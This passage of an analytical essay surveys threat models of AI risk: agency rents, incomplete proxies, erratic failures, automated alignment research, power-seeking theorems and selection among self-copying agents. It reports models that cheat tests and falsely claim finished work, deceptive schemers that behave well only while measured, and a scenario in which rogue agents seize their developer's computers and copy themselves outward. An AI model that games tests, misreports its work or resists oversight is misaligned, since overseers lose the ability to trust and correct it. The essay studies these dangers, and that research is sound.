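Most agency models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. This assumption matters less for Christiano's story than for an older one, which Carlier and Davidson associate with the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the older story, a single system suddenly becomes far more capable than any other and pursues a simple goal in a way its designers never foresaw. The harm happens during the delegated task, so according to Carlier and Davidson, the story does imply enormous agency rents.

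The microeconomist Daniel Garrett gave an example in which a principal rewards an agent for reducing carbon dioxide and believes that capturing and storing the gas is the only way to do it. If the agent knows of a chemical reaction that would also work but would indirectly kill everyone, the principal has given the agent an incentive to kill everyone. Garrett suggested that economists may have paid this problem little attention because the conclusion follows so directly from the assumptions. Carlier and Davidson conclude that modelling the problem would teach people little, because they need to know whether the principal really will overlook a catastrophic action, and a modeller has to assume the answer.

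Hanson disagreed in the comments under their post. He argued that real principals are unaware of many things their agents can do, and that economists would have had good reason to model this unawareness if models without it failed to explain much of what goes wrong. He also said that a model can be useful even when its conclusions follow directly from its assumptions, as with supply and demand. In his view, anyone who thinks AI is different should either argue that the unawareness is of a new type or scale, or build the models. They told Hanson they accepted that the Bostrom and Yudkowsky story involves unawareness on a very different scale from ordinary cases, and that this counts somewhat against the story. But they argued that unawareness on that scale would follow fairly naturally from a sudden and massive gap in intelligence.

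Hanson also denied having said that the literature was strong evidence against high rents. He had argued that the burden of proof falls on those who believe the relationship between humans and AI is radically different from the ones economists have studied. He added that critics can object to the assumptions of any theory in any field. The burden does fall on anyone who predicts unusually large rents, but Christiano does not predict them in his clarified argument. He still has to show that AI systems would keep what they earned, and that their savings would grow to rival what people hold.

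### What if nobody can enforce the contract?

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, objected in May 2019 that Hanson had considered only settings where strong institutions punish agents who go too far. He pointed to child monarchs who lacked that protection. Edward V of England lost his throne, and probably his life, to his protector Richard III. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya in what is now Thailand, lost his throne to his chief administrator after 36 days. But a commenter noted that Armstrong had picked out failures. A fairer test of whether smarter advisers are more dangerous would compare how often advisers depose child rulers and adult ones.

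Carlier and Davidson accept that most agency models assume enforceable contracts, and that this assumption fails if people are too weak to punish AI systems. But they don't think this is the main flaw in Hanson's argument. They argue that if people couldn't enforce contracts with AI systems, they would quickly notice and stop using them, so contracts should be enforceable wherever AI is in use. A commenter doubted this, because people might tolerate small losses from systems that were otherwise very useful, and a deceptive system might give no warning. The doubt seems justified, since the influence seekers in Christiano's story behave well as long as it benefits them, and people have little reason to stop using them until it is too late.

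Another commenter thought legal contracts were irrelevant because people delegate tasks to an AI system by setting its motivations. Enforcement would be automatic if the system had the intended motivations, but alignment researchers do not know how to guarantee that it does.

Some economists do study agreements that leave important things out, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield base their account of alignment on that work. Kolt (2026) argues that AI agents will require new technical and legal infrastructure. Both points support part of Armstrong's objection. The standard models can help estimate what AI agents would earn while courts and regulators function, but not whether those institutions would survive once the agents became rich.

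### Influence without rents

Carlier and Davidson emphasise that rents are also too narrow a measure of what could go wrong. Rents leave out harm to people other than the principal, and anything an agent later does with its gains. They can also miss influence that an agent gains without any loss to the principal at the time. For example, the advisers in Part II of Christiano's story become more influential by giving good advice, which leaves their clients with no shortfall to report.

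People could lose influence even if no AI system sought it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. As AI replaces people in one role after another, that need disappears, and people lose much of their influence over institutions. This resembles Part I of Christiano's story, and it could happen even if AI agents earned no rents.

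Basic evidence is missing about the influence that does depend on rents. In 2020 Carlier and Davidson could find no research on rent extraction by AI agents. They also thought researchers should clarify what it would mean for an AI system to earn and use a rent, since operators switch some systems off after each run. Phelps and Ranson later tested AI agents in a simple online shopping task and summarised the results in a comment under Hanson's post. Agents built on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives. This shows a conflict between principal and agent, but not that the agent gained anything it could keep. To test the premises about saving and influence, researchers would need to know what share of its gains an AI agent keeps after the task and how much influence those savings give it.

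### Has anyone changed their mind?

Hanson held to his position in his 2020 comments, and Carlier and Davidson gave up only the claim that rents are inevitable. Christiano has become much more worried. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he guessed that failure to align AI would make the future 10 or 20 per cent worse in expectation, which already allowed for the chance that alignment succeeds. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he put the risk of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued at full speed. The same month he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. These later estimates are not directly comparable with the 2021 guess, because they give the chance of a takeover rather than the expected loss of value.

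The route to takeover has changed as well. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises Christiano's recent scenario, in which a rogue swarm of agents gains effective control of the AI company that built it and copies itself to outside computers. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government. Such agents would seize their developer's computers, so they would not need to spend years saving rents. They might not need much wealth to get human help either. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that an AI system could recruit human allies and play people with conflicting goals against each other.

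This is largely consistent with Christiano's earlier theory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, judges that, apart from the timing, the picture is remarkably close to what Christiano might have described in 2016. In the 2019 essay, Christiano also expected that if AI progressed fast enough, the same basic problems would arise inside an AI lab instead of across the world. Ordinary rents matter most if progress is slow, because agents would then have time to save them.

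## Which threat models need only waste?

Some threat models (accounts of how an AI system could cause serious harm) do not require any agent to save its gains, or even to make any. One example is Part I of Christiano's story, in which AI systems pursue whatever people can measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when pursuing an incomplete measure does unlimited damage.

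### Optimising an incomplete measure

In their model, a human cares about several attributes of the world and relies on a robot to change them. The model makes these assumptions:

- The human's utility, a number for how well off the human is, changes smoothly and rises with every attribute.
- Resources are limited, so past some point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another.
- Each attribute has a minimum value.
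- The robot's goal is a proxy that rises with the attributes it covers but leaves out at least one that the human cares about.
- The robot keeps improving the proxy until it is as high as the available resources allow.

Suppose the human has a budget of 10 to split between two goods, and utility is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. The best split is 5 and 5, which gives 2√5, or about 4.47. If the proxy includes only the first good, the robot moves the whole budget into it and utility falls to √10, or about 3.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in general, if the robot's changes settle down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum, because the robot could still turn anything above the minimum into something the proxy includes.

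The minimum may be tolerable. If the human had started with 1 of each good and 8 unspent, utility would have risen from 2 to 3.16, and the human would have been better off with the robot. A second theorem gives the conditions for disaster. For every level of utility, the feasible states of the world that are at least that good must form a compact set, which means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. When this holds, pursuing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that some omitted attribute has a low enough minimum. The condition is also necessary, because without it a robot could push at least one incomplete proxy to its limit while repeatedly bringing the human back to an acceptable level of utility.

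Waste isn't disastrous in the square-root example because the second good can't fall below zero, and having none of it is not so bad. If utility is instead the sum of the logarithms of the two amounts, the best split is still 5 and 5, which gives about 3.22. With 9.99 of the first good and 0.01 of the second, utility is about −2.30, and it falls without limit as the second good runs out. This example meets the theorem's conditions exactly if we record each good by its logarithm, which has no lower limit. Logarithms suit goods like food or clean air, since no amount of anything else makes up for having none. So waste can be catastrophic even though the robot takes nothing for itself.

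Early results may also mislead a designer into thinking that a proxy works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulate a content recommender whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The proxy covers only revenue and engagement. The designer's utility rises at first, then levels off and drops quickly. It eventually falls below its starting point whichever two of the four attributes the proxy covers.

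In the budget example, the human still owns everything the budget bought, but in the wrong proportions. Nobody else gains the utility the human loses, so the loss is deadweight. A real company might keep the extra advertising revenue while its users bore most of the harm, but the recommender, like the agent in Pinter's model, would own nothing.

How often the human can step in determines whether anyone can reverse the harm. In the worst case, the robot destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore consider an "efficient" robot, which reduces omitted attributes only as far as the proxy requires. Efficiency alone doesn't prevent harm, since the robot in the budget example destroys nothing but still does damage by moving money around. But efficiency lets the human gain by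 revising the proxy. Suppose the split is 8 and 2, for a utility of 4.24. A little more of the second good is worth twice as much as a little more of the first, so the human tells the robot to increase the second. Utility rises to 4.47 at 5 and 5, and the human must then stop the robot. Otherwise utility falls back to 4.24 at 2 and 8, and to 3.16 at 0 and 10.

This remedy works only if the human notices the damage in time and the robot does not resist correction. It also can't restore a neglected good that is permanently lost, such as an extinct species. The robot could instead hold every omitted attribute constant, but designers would struggle to enforce this for many attributes they haven't listed. Another option is to stop early, while utility is still rising. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the theorem with research on limiting how hard a system optimises.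 The theorem describes what happens in the limit and gives no estimate of how close real systems come to it.

### Failing without a consistent goal

Unlike the robot in that model, real AI systems often waver. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. Erratic failures would resemble industrial accidents. In a blog post about the work, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down.

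They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average result and the correct one. Variance is how much the results differ from run to run. "Error-incoherence" is variance divided by error, so it is 0 when a model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 when its mistakes follow no pattern.

For example, suppose a model's code passes a test in 24 runs out of 30. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the error is 0.2, bias squared is 0.2² = 0.04, and variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. Error-incoherence is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8. If the code fails all 30 times, error-incoherence is 0. For a single test that the model fails at least once, error-incoherence equals the pass rate.

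The study covers Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family (up to 32 billion parameters), all of which were current in the summer of 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge (the GPQA and MMLU benchmarks), fixed software bugs (500 tasks from SWE-bench) and answered questions about topics such as self-preservation. Hägele and colleagues also trained small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function.

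The clearest result is that the longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Errors in the longer attempts were more incoherent, even though the long and short attempts were about equally accurate.

The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as consistent as those of smaller models, or less consistent, but this trend was noisy. In the imitation task, extra size reduced bias faster than variance, so the larger models' remaining errors were more incoherent. The study also includes an earlier survey. Four people listed 60 AI models, animals, humans and institutions, five others ranked them by intelligence,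 and six more ranked them by coherence. Entries ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence, but these rankings are a few people's impressions and add little to the experiments.

### Criticism of the study

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the paper switched between its technical definition of incoherence and the ordinary meaning of the word. Under the technical definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, while a powerful model with tiny errors could be highly incoherent and still pursue goals contrary to its users' interests. RobertM also argued that coherence stayed the same or increased with model size in most of the experiments, and that the small models in the imitation task had high bias because they lacked ability, which is weak evidence of what a superintelligent system would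 be disposed to do.

The researchers accepted part of this. One replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and the revised blog post describes the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. But another researcher defended the paper's main argument, arguing that a model whose few errors are mostly variance is less worrying because any unintended goal it pursued would change from run to run. On this view, a deceptive schemer would consistently reach an outcome nobody wanted, which would show up as bias. RobertM answered that a schemer might look friendly for as long as anyone was measuring it. That seems right for any test the schemer can recognise, since the measure only counts errors the model makes during the test.

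A different objection to the result on length comes from *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, which suggests that some questions may allow only one plausible answer after a short chain of reasoning but several after a long one. The longer attempts would then disagree more because of the questions themselves, whichever model answered them. The comparison of attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

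*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure lumps together failures with different causes. A model may lose track of something it read earlier, never look for information it needs, or understand the situation and choose wrongly. The essay proposes repeating the crucial information just before the decision and giving the model an explicit way to ask for more. Failures that persist after both changes would point to a problem with the model's values. The author expects few to persist but has not run the test.

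### Why consistency does not reveal who gains

Even a perfectly consistent error need not come from a goal. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) studied repeated runs by 11 model families and interpreted constant failure on a task as a lack of capability. Failures on tasks that a model sometimes completed looked more like random drift away from a working method. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4's success rate in one set of tasks fell from 96 per cent to 4 per cent as the tasks got longer. When a model fails nearly every time, the task is probably too hard for it.

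The measure also doesn't show whether the agent keeps anything. In the earlier example, a company gives an agent 1,000 GPU-hours and 300 go astray. Suppose the company runs the agent 1,000 times, and the agent misuses 300 hours in one run out of ten. The average is 30 misused hours and the correct number is zero, so bias squared is 900. The average squared error is 9,000, so variance is 8,100 and error-incoherence is 0.9. The calculation is the same whether the agent wastes the hours or sells them for $450 and puts the money in an account that all its runs share.

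| What the agent does with the 300 hours | Error-incoherence | Money it controls after 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a failing step in every run | 0 | 0 |
| Repeats a failing step in one run out of ten | 0.9 | 0 |
| Sells them in every run | 0 | $450,000 |
| Sells them in one run out of ten | 0.9 | $45,000 |

Consistency probably helps an agent accumulate resources. If one run gathered money but other runs spent it on failing loops or forgot the account, little would build up. High variance is therefore weak evidence against a sustained plan to gather resources. But the experiments measured wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and failed software tests, which give a model nothing to keep, so they can't show how often models would capture resources if they had the chance.

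An accidental failure destroys value without transferring it to anyone. It is easy to reverse if someone can discard the result and try again, which an operator can do with a faulty program but not with a meltdown. Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers to the same question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. They point out that averaging rarely works for actions in the world, because nobody can reset the world between attempts.

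Hägele and colleagues also think badly chosen goals matter, even when models behave erratically. They worry that if developers train models on the wrong objective, that mistake will come to dominate as models grow more capable and their other errors shrink. They recommend more work on reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and on poorly specified goals. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerns the same danger.

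### Safety research that looks right and is wrong

Rerunning a system will often expose an erratic mistake, but not one that looks right every time. Several researchers fear that such mistakes will spoil the work AI systems do on AI safety. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a 2025 post, quotes alignment researcher John Wentworth's version of this worry. In it, a lab builds an AI that can greatly speed up research and asks it how to align a superintelligence. The AI produces "slop", which looks fine at first glance. The lab can't check the answer by building a superintelligence, because a failed test could kill everyone.

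*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, develops the argument in most detail. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to show that the next is safe. The research ends in an overall assessment of how likely the next agent is to be scheming, defined as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The paper assumes that the agents doing the research are not scheming, and argues that the assessment could still be badly wrong.

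One reason is that developers can't put a powerful system in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They have to study stand-ins, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal. People often judge such questions poorly. If developers train agents to satisfy human reviewers, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

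The assessment can also fail when no individual piece of research is wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next agent is safe, but all rely on the same unproven assumption. Suppose the odds of scheming start at even and each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1 per cent. If the shared assumption makes the ten papers no more informative than one, the probability is one third. Agents that share training data and weights may produce many papers linked in this way, and reviewers may have little time to find the links.

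In most sciences, later work corrects over-optimistic assessments. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because the first clear sign of such an error may be the behaviour of a misaligned system that is already in use.

### Is this already happening?

Ryan Greenblatt describes a mild version in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), based mainly on work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large tasks that were hard to check, the models often stopped early, claimed to have finished and played down what they had left out. When Greenblatt asked one to convert a program to a different way of handling tasks, it wrote new versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed. When asked directly, the model said it had not done the conversion.

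Greenblatt thinks this more likely comes from training that rewarded work for looking successful than from sabotage or a coherent hidden goal. Such training would have given the models a loose collection of habits that make work look good. An agent like this gains at most a high score. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* likewise focuses mainly on an AI that can't plausibly overpower its developers, but whose drive to score well makes its safety work too sloppy to reduce risk.

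These are one researcher's experiences on tasks that push models to their limits, but there is similar evidence from other sources. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own reports that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29 per cent of samples. Developers may well fix many such problems. In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks equally hard for the models of the time. In the same essay, Greenblatt predicted that the behaviour will very likely persist where even human experts disagree about the right answer, as they often do in safety research.

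A second AI can check the work, but Greenblatt found that persuasive write-ups sometimes fooled the reviewers, especially if nobody had told them what kind of cheating to look for. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) collected human labels for each step of 2,620 agent runs and found that every AI judge it tested was biased, either flagging too many correct runs or missing real failures.

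### How much can people check?

Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). Much alignment research consists of experiments, and people have a good record of judging ordinary experimental science. Conceptual research is harder to judge, but automated experimenters could do a lot of work on better ways to evaluate it. Carlsmith also expects evaluation problems to slow the automation of other research, including AI capabilities research, so companies would have a reason to solve them.

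Some evidence supports the hopeful view. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents devise training methods and data to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the failures they targeted while largely preserving general ability. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and they say it is hard to tell whether automation speeds up progress on alignment as a whole. Both sides would expect this kind of success, but they disagree about how far it extends. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even routine experiments involve judgements that are hard to check, such as which bad behaviours to look for and whether a better score means a safer model.

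A commenter under *Anti-Slop Interventions?* thinks the focus on slop is a mistake. The commenter argues that an aligned superintelligence is harder to build than just any superintelligence, so by default AI assistants will fail to solve alignment in time, whether they produce convincing nonsense or admit that they don't know. This may be true, but if the assistants admit that they don't know, the lab knows it has no solution and can decide to wait. It would see no reason to wait if they gave it a convincing but false safety assessment.

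At first the loss is only the computing capacity and staff time spent on bad research, along with the good research they could have produced. Nobody gains what is lost. If the lab finds the errors before it deploys the next system, it can discard the work but can't recover the time. Once a dangerous system is in use, the harm may be permanent. The research agents need not gain anything themselves, but in the case that most concerns Bowkis and colleagues, the system those agents wrongly approve is a schemer, which might well seize resources. Waste by one generation of agents would then have removed the safeguard against capture by the next. If the approved system were instead an obedient optimiser of an incomplete proxy, it could cause a catastrophe without any agent gaining resources.

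## Which threat models need the agent to accumulate resources?

Contamination from a nuclear meltdown is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist the cleanup. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, contrasts this passive damage with an AI system that works to keep its power while people try to take it away. To do that for long, the system needs resources such as money, computing capacity or access to other systems, so threat models of this kind have to explain how AI agents would gain control of those resources.

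### Why most goals call for more resources

The most familiar explanation is that an agent can achieve almost any goal more easily with more resources. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro proposed a version of this idea in 2008, and Bostrom named it the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. Some things are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that intelligent agents will probably pursue them whatever they ultimately want. An agent can therefore seek resources without valuing them for their own sake. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky imagined one that turned the whole planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

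Critics have replied that this projects human drives onto machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to settle the question mathematically. They model the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states that an agent moves between by taking actions. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

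Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. To measure the power of a state, they draw reward functions at random, work out how well an optimal agent starting there could do on each, and take the average:

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average over *R* of [*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V* is the most reward the agent can collect from state *s* onwards under reward function *R*. The discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher γ gives later rewards more weight. The formula subtracts the reward for *s* because the agent is already there and can't change it. The fraction in front turns the total into an average per step.

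Suppose an agent can either shut down and stay in that state for ever, or keep running and then choose one of three other states to stay in for ever. Each final state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. Shutting down has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. Running has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, shutdown is the best choice with probability 1/4, because each of the four final states is equally likely to have the highest reward. With 99 alternatives instead of three, the probability falls to 1/100.

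The theorem does not depend on random rewards. Take a reward function that gives 1 for being shut down and 0 for the other final states. An agent with this goal shuts down. But there are three other final states that could have had the 1, and in each of those versions the agent keeps running. Turner and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for every reward function: when its rewards are reassigned among the states in every possible way, at least as many versions favour the larger set of outcomes as favour the smaller one. The main result has these conditions:

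- The world has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- The agent follows an optimal policy and cares only about its long-run average reward.
- The larger set of outcomes contains a copy of the smaller set, so that swapping the labels of some states turns one into part of the other.
- The outcomes in the two sets share no states with the remaining outcomes.

Another result covers agents that discount the future, but it requires symmetries that are harder to find. Shutdown often meets the conditions because a system that has shut down has only one possible future, while a running system usually has many.

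### Does the theorem apply to real agents?

Turner and colleagues warn that they have not proved that superintelligent systems will seek power, and that trained policies are rarely optimal. They still expect their main conclusions to apply to trained policies, because reinforcement learning is meant to bring policies closer to optimal.

One of their own examples shows why the gap matters. An agent can go left, where it will easily find two final states, or right, where there are three but only one is easy to find. To reach either of the others, it has to pick a single correct action from an astronomically large number. An optimal agent therefore has more power on the right, but a realistic one has more on the left. Similarly, credits add nothing to an agent's power if it doesn't know how to redeem them.

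Training might also produce agents that care little about the future. If the agent in the shutdown example cared only about its next reward, shutting down and running would be equally likely to be best, since each would give it one random reward. An agent that wants only a high score on its current test is in a similar position. The argument is therefore stronger for agents with long-term goals than for agents that consume their benefits immediately.

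Another objection is that the theorem counts reward functions as if they were all equally likely, although developers choose goals with care. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that it may be hard to specify a goal that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorem can't show how often developers will fail to do so.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow challenges the thesis itself in *Instrumental Divergence*. Using decision theory, Gallow finds that agents with randomly chosen desires would tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their desires and give them more choices later. Gallow finds no similar general tendency to acquire resources, and concludes that the tendencies that do exist support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe only weakly at best.

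A defender can reply that money and computing capacity keep an agent's choices open, so a lean towards later choices will often amount to a lean towards resources. That seems right when resources are easy to acquire, but an agent may have to spend time getting them, and may provoke its operator into shutting it down. Turner and colleagues also show that an action leading to more power can be less likely to be optimal. In one small environment, the action that leads to a power of 3/4 is optimal with probability 1/3, while the action that leads to a power of 2/3 is optimal with probability 2/3. They conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they have not proved it.

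### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is about the systems that developers will build, so it does not need a claim about most possible goals. It has six premises about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes the ones before it. The table shows what happens to these premises if misaligned agents only waste resources. This could be because the agents never seek power, or because they seek it and always fail to keep it.

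| Premise | If agents never seek power | If they never keep it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers can afford to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would gain them | Stands | Stands |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | Stands | Stands |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | Fails | Can stand |
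| 4. Some deployed systems seek power on a scale that does more than $1 trillion of damage in total | Fails | Can stand |
| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | Fails | Fails, unless the attempts themselves wreck civilisation |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | Never applies | Applies only in that case |

Carlsmith's fourth premise requires the damage to come from seeking power, so a trillion dollars of waste would not satisfy it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) likewise treats misaligned goals and power-seeking as separate claims. Someone could think misalignment is almost certain and still reject Carlsmith's conclusion.

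In 2021, Carlsmith estimated a 5 per cent chance that all six premises would come true by 2070, and in May 2022 he raised this to more than 10 per cent. He calls these estimates subjective and highly unstable. He also thinks the popular comparison between humans and chimpanzees is far from conclusive, because chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while people will control much of the process that produces AI agents.

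### Agents that spread because they gain resources

That control might weaken if agents reproduce. Boudry observes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that most commentators on catastrophic AI risk rely on instrumental convergence and ignore natural selection. Selection doesn't require any agent to work out that power is useful. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, they pass on their characteristics, and some variants propagate faster than others. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks had applied this reasoning to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023).

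*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) turns the idea into an economic model. Machines use electricity to make both consumer goods and new machines. Each machine's software contains a number *h*, and the machine turns its first *h* units of output into copies of itself and the rest into consumer goods. People divide a fixed supply of electricity among the machines.

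Suppose each machine makes 3 units of output, uses *h* of them to build new machines, and lasts one round. If *h* is 1, the machine replaces itself and people get the other 2. If a copying error raises *h* to 1.1, people get 1.9. With the same electricity, each faulty machine would have about 117 descendants after 50 rounds, while each normal machine would still have one.

Whether the fault spreads depends on how well buyers can detect it. If they can inspect the software perfectly, the price of faulty machines can fall to zero. Firms then lose money by making extra copies, so they cut the electricity and the fault stays contained. If buyers can't tell machines apart, then in the only stable outcome, machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

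Ely and Szentes prove that the outcome is just as bad if buyers see a slightly noisy count of how many copies each machine makes. Suppose the count can be up to 0.1 too high or too low, and larger errors are steadily rarer (a triangular distribution). A machine that makes 1.01 copies gives a suspicious count only 0.5 per cent of the time. Even if buyers then destroy all its offspring, its line still spreads, growing by a factor of at least 1.01 × 0.995, or about 1.005, each round. A machine that makes 1.05 copies gives a suspicious count 12.5 per cent of the time. The same calculation gives a factor of 0.92, so a line that deviates this much can die out.

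The proof depends on errors near the limit being rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the machine making 1.01 copies would give a suspicious count 5 per cent of the time, and the calculation would give 0.96, so the proof would no longer show that the fault spreads. The theorem also identifies which outcomes are stable but not how long they take to arrive. At a growth factor of 1.005, a faulty line needs about 1,400 rounds to grow a thousandfold. The model also has no government that could step in as consumption fell. Real AI systems might not change through small copying errors either. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that evolution will work very differently once AI systems design their successors.

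In this model, a lineage of copies accumulates hardware, though each machine lasts only one round. No machine wants or owns anything, and people own the firms and the electricity throughout.

### Can a population of agents police itself?

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) assumes that people have lost control over the economy and asks whether AI agents could keep one another aligned. In the model, agents run farms that grow either hops or barley, and they have to trade to make beer. Each farm gives some of its beer to people and invests the rest in expansion. Existing farms gain new farms in proportion to what they invest, and the new farms inherit their principles. A farm that gives more to people therefore expands more slowly.

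Farms could respond by refusing to trade with selfish ones. But if nobody checks whether a farm enforces this rule, a farm that stops enforcing it loses nothing, and selfish farms can then find partners and spread. Adding a second rule that requires enforcement has the same problem, because nobody checks that rule either. Chassang shows that a rule that refers to itself avoids this problem. If farms trade only with farms that follow the whole rule, including this restriction on whom to trade with, they can drive out any rare farm that deviates.

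Generous farms remain vulnerable to larger groups of selfish farms. Suppose that generous farms give away half their beer, that a fraction *u* of farms is selfish, and that each type trades only with its own. A selfish farm finds a partner with probability *u* and invests everything, while a generous farm finds one with probability 1 − *u* and invests half. Selfish farms grow faster once *u* exceeds (1 − *u*)/2, which happens at one third, so generous farms need more than two thirds of the population to grow faster. If farms occasionally switch type at random, the population therefore ends up selfish most of the time. With only ten farms and very rare switches, the long-run share of generous farms is about 0.2 per cent.

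Chassang's solution is "pragmatic" enforcement, in which farms share their beer and shun selfish partners only while pragmatic farms are a large majority. If farms can switch between the pragmatic and selfish types, then under certain conditions the whole population is pragmatic at least half the time.

Chassang tested these ideas on 100 farms run by OpenAI's gpt-6-luna model, with ten runs of 100 rounds for each set of starting principles:

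| Starting principles | Beer produced | Beer given to people | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share with people | 17,016 | 2,371 | 14% |
| Also refuse partners who do not share | 15,787 | 3,412 | 22% |
| Also refuse partners who do not enforce | 13,034 | 3,472 | 27% |
| Enforce strictly only while sharing is common | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33% |

Under the first three sets, farms were instructed to give people at least half their beer, but by the last 20 rounds they gave only about 6 per cent. Pragmatic farms gave people more throughout, though the share they gave also fell. Competition may not explain all of the decline. To speed up the simulation, Chassang replaced 40 farms each round and gave every farm a 25 per cent chance of having a principle rewritten from scratch, which could reduce generosity even without selection.

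The scheme also requires that agents read one another's principles accurately and that production stay spread among many agents. A single dominant producer would not need partners who could refuse to trade. Chassang also acknowledges that agents in the 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face appear to have spread ideas to one another without fully copying themselves.

Selection might favour agents that help people if those agents depend on people for resources. In the model of *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour can grow faster in the long run than either alone. But helping may give an AI lineage no advantage over its rivals, even if it depends on human resources, and when help is too poorly targeted, selection favours agents with no alignment at all.

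The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich raise a more basic objection in *The Selfish Machine*. They argue that as long as people choose which AI systems to copy, they can choose docile ones, as breeders do with animals. Boudry and Friederich agree that AI systems reproducing without supervision could be gravely dangerous. But according to a study described by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, unless control over reproduction is perfect, selection most strongly favours traits that help systems escape it. Selecting for intelligence makes this worse, because more intelligent systems are better at deceiving the breeder. Both sides treat human control over copying as decisive but disagree about whether people can keep it.

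### Losing influence without theft

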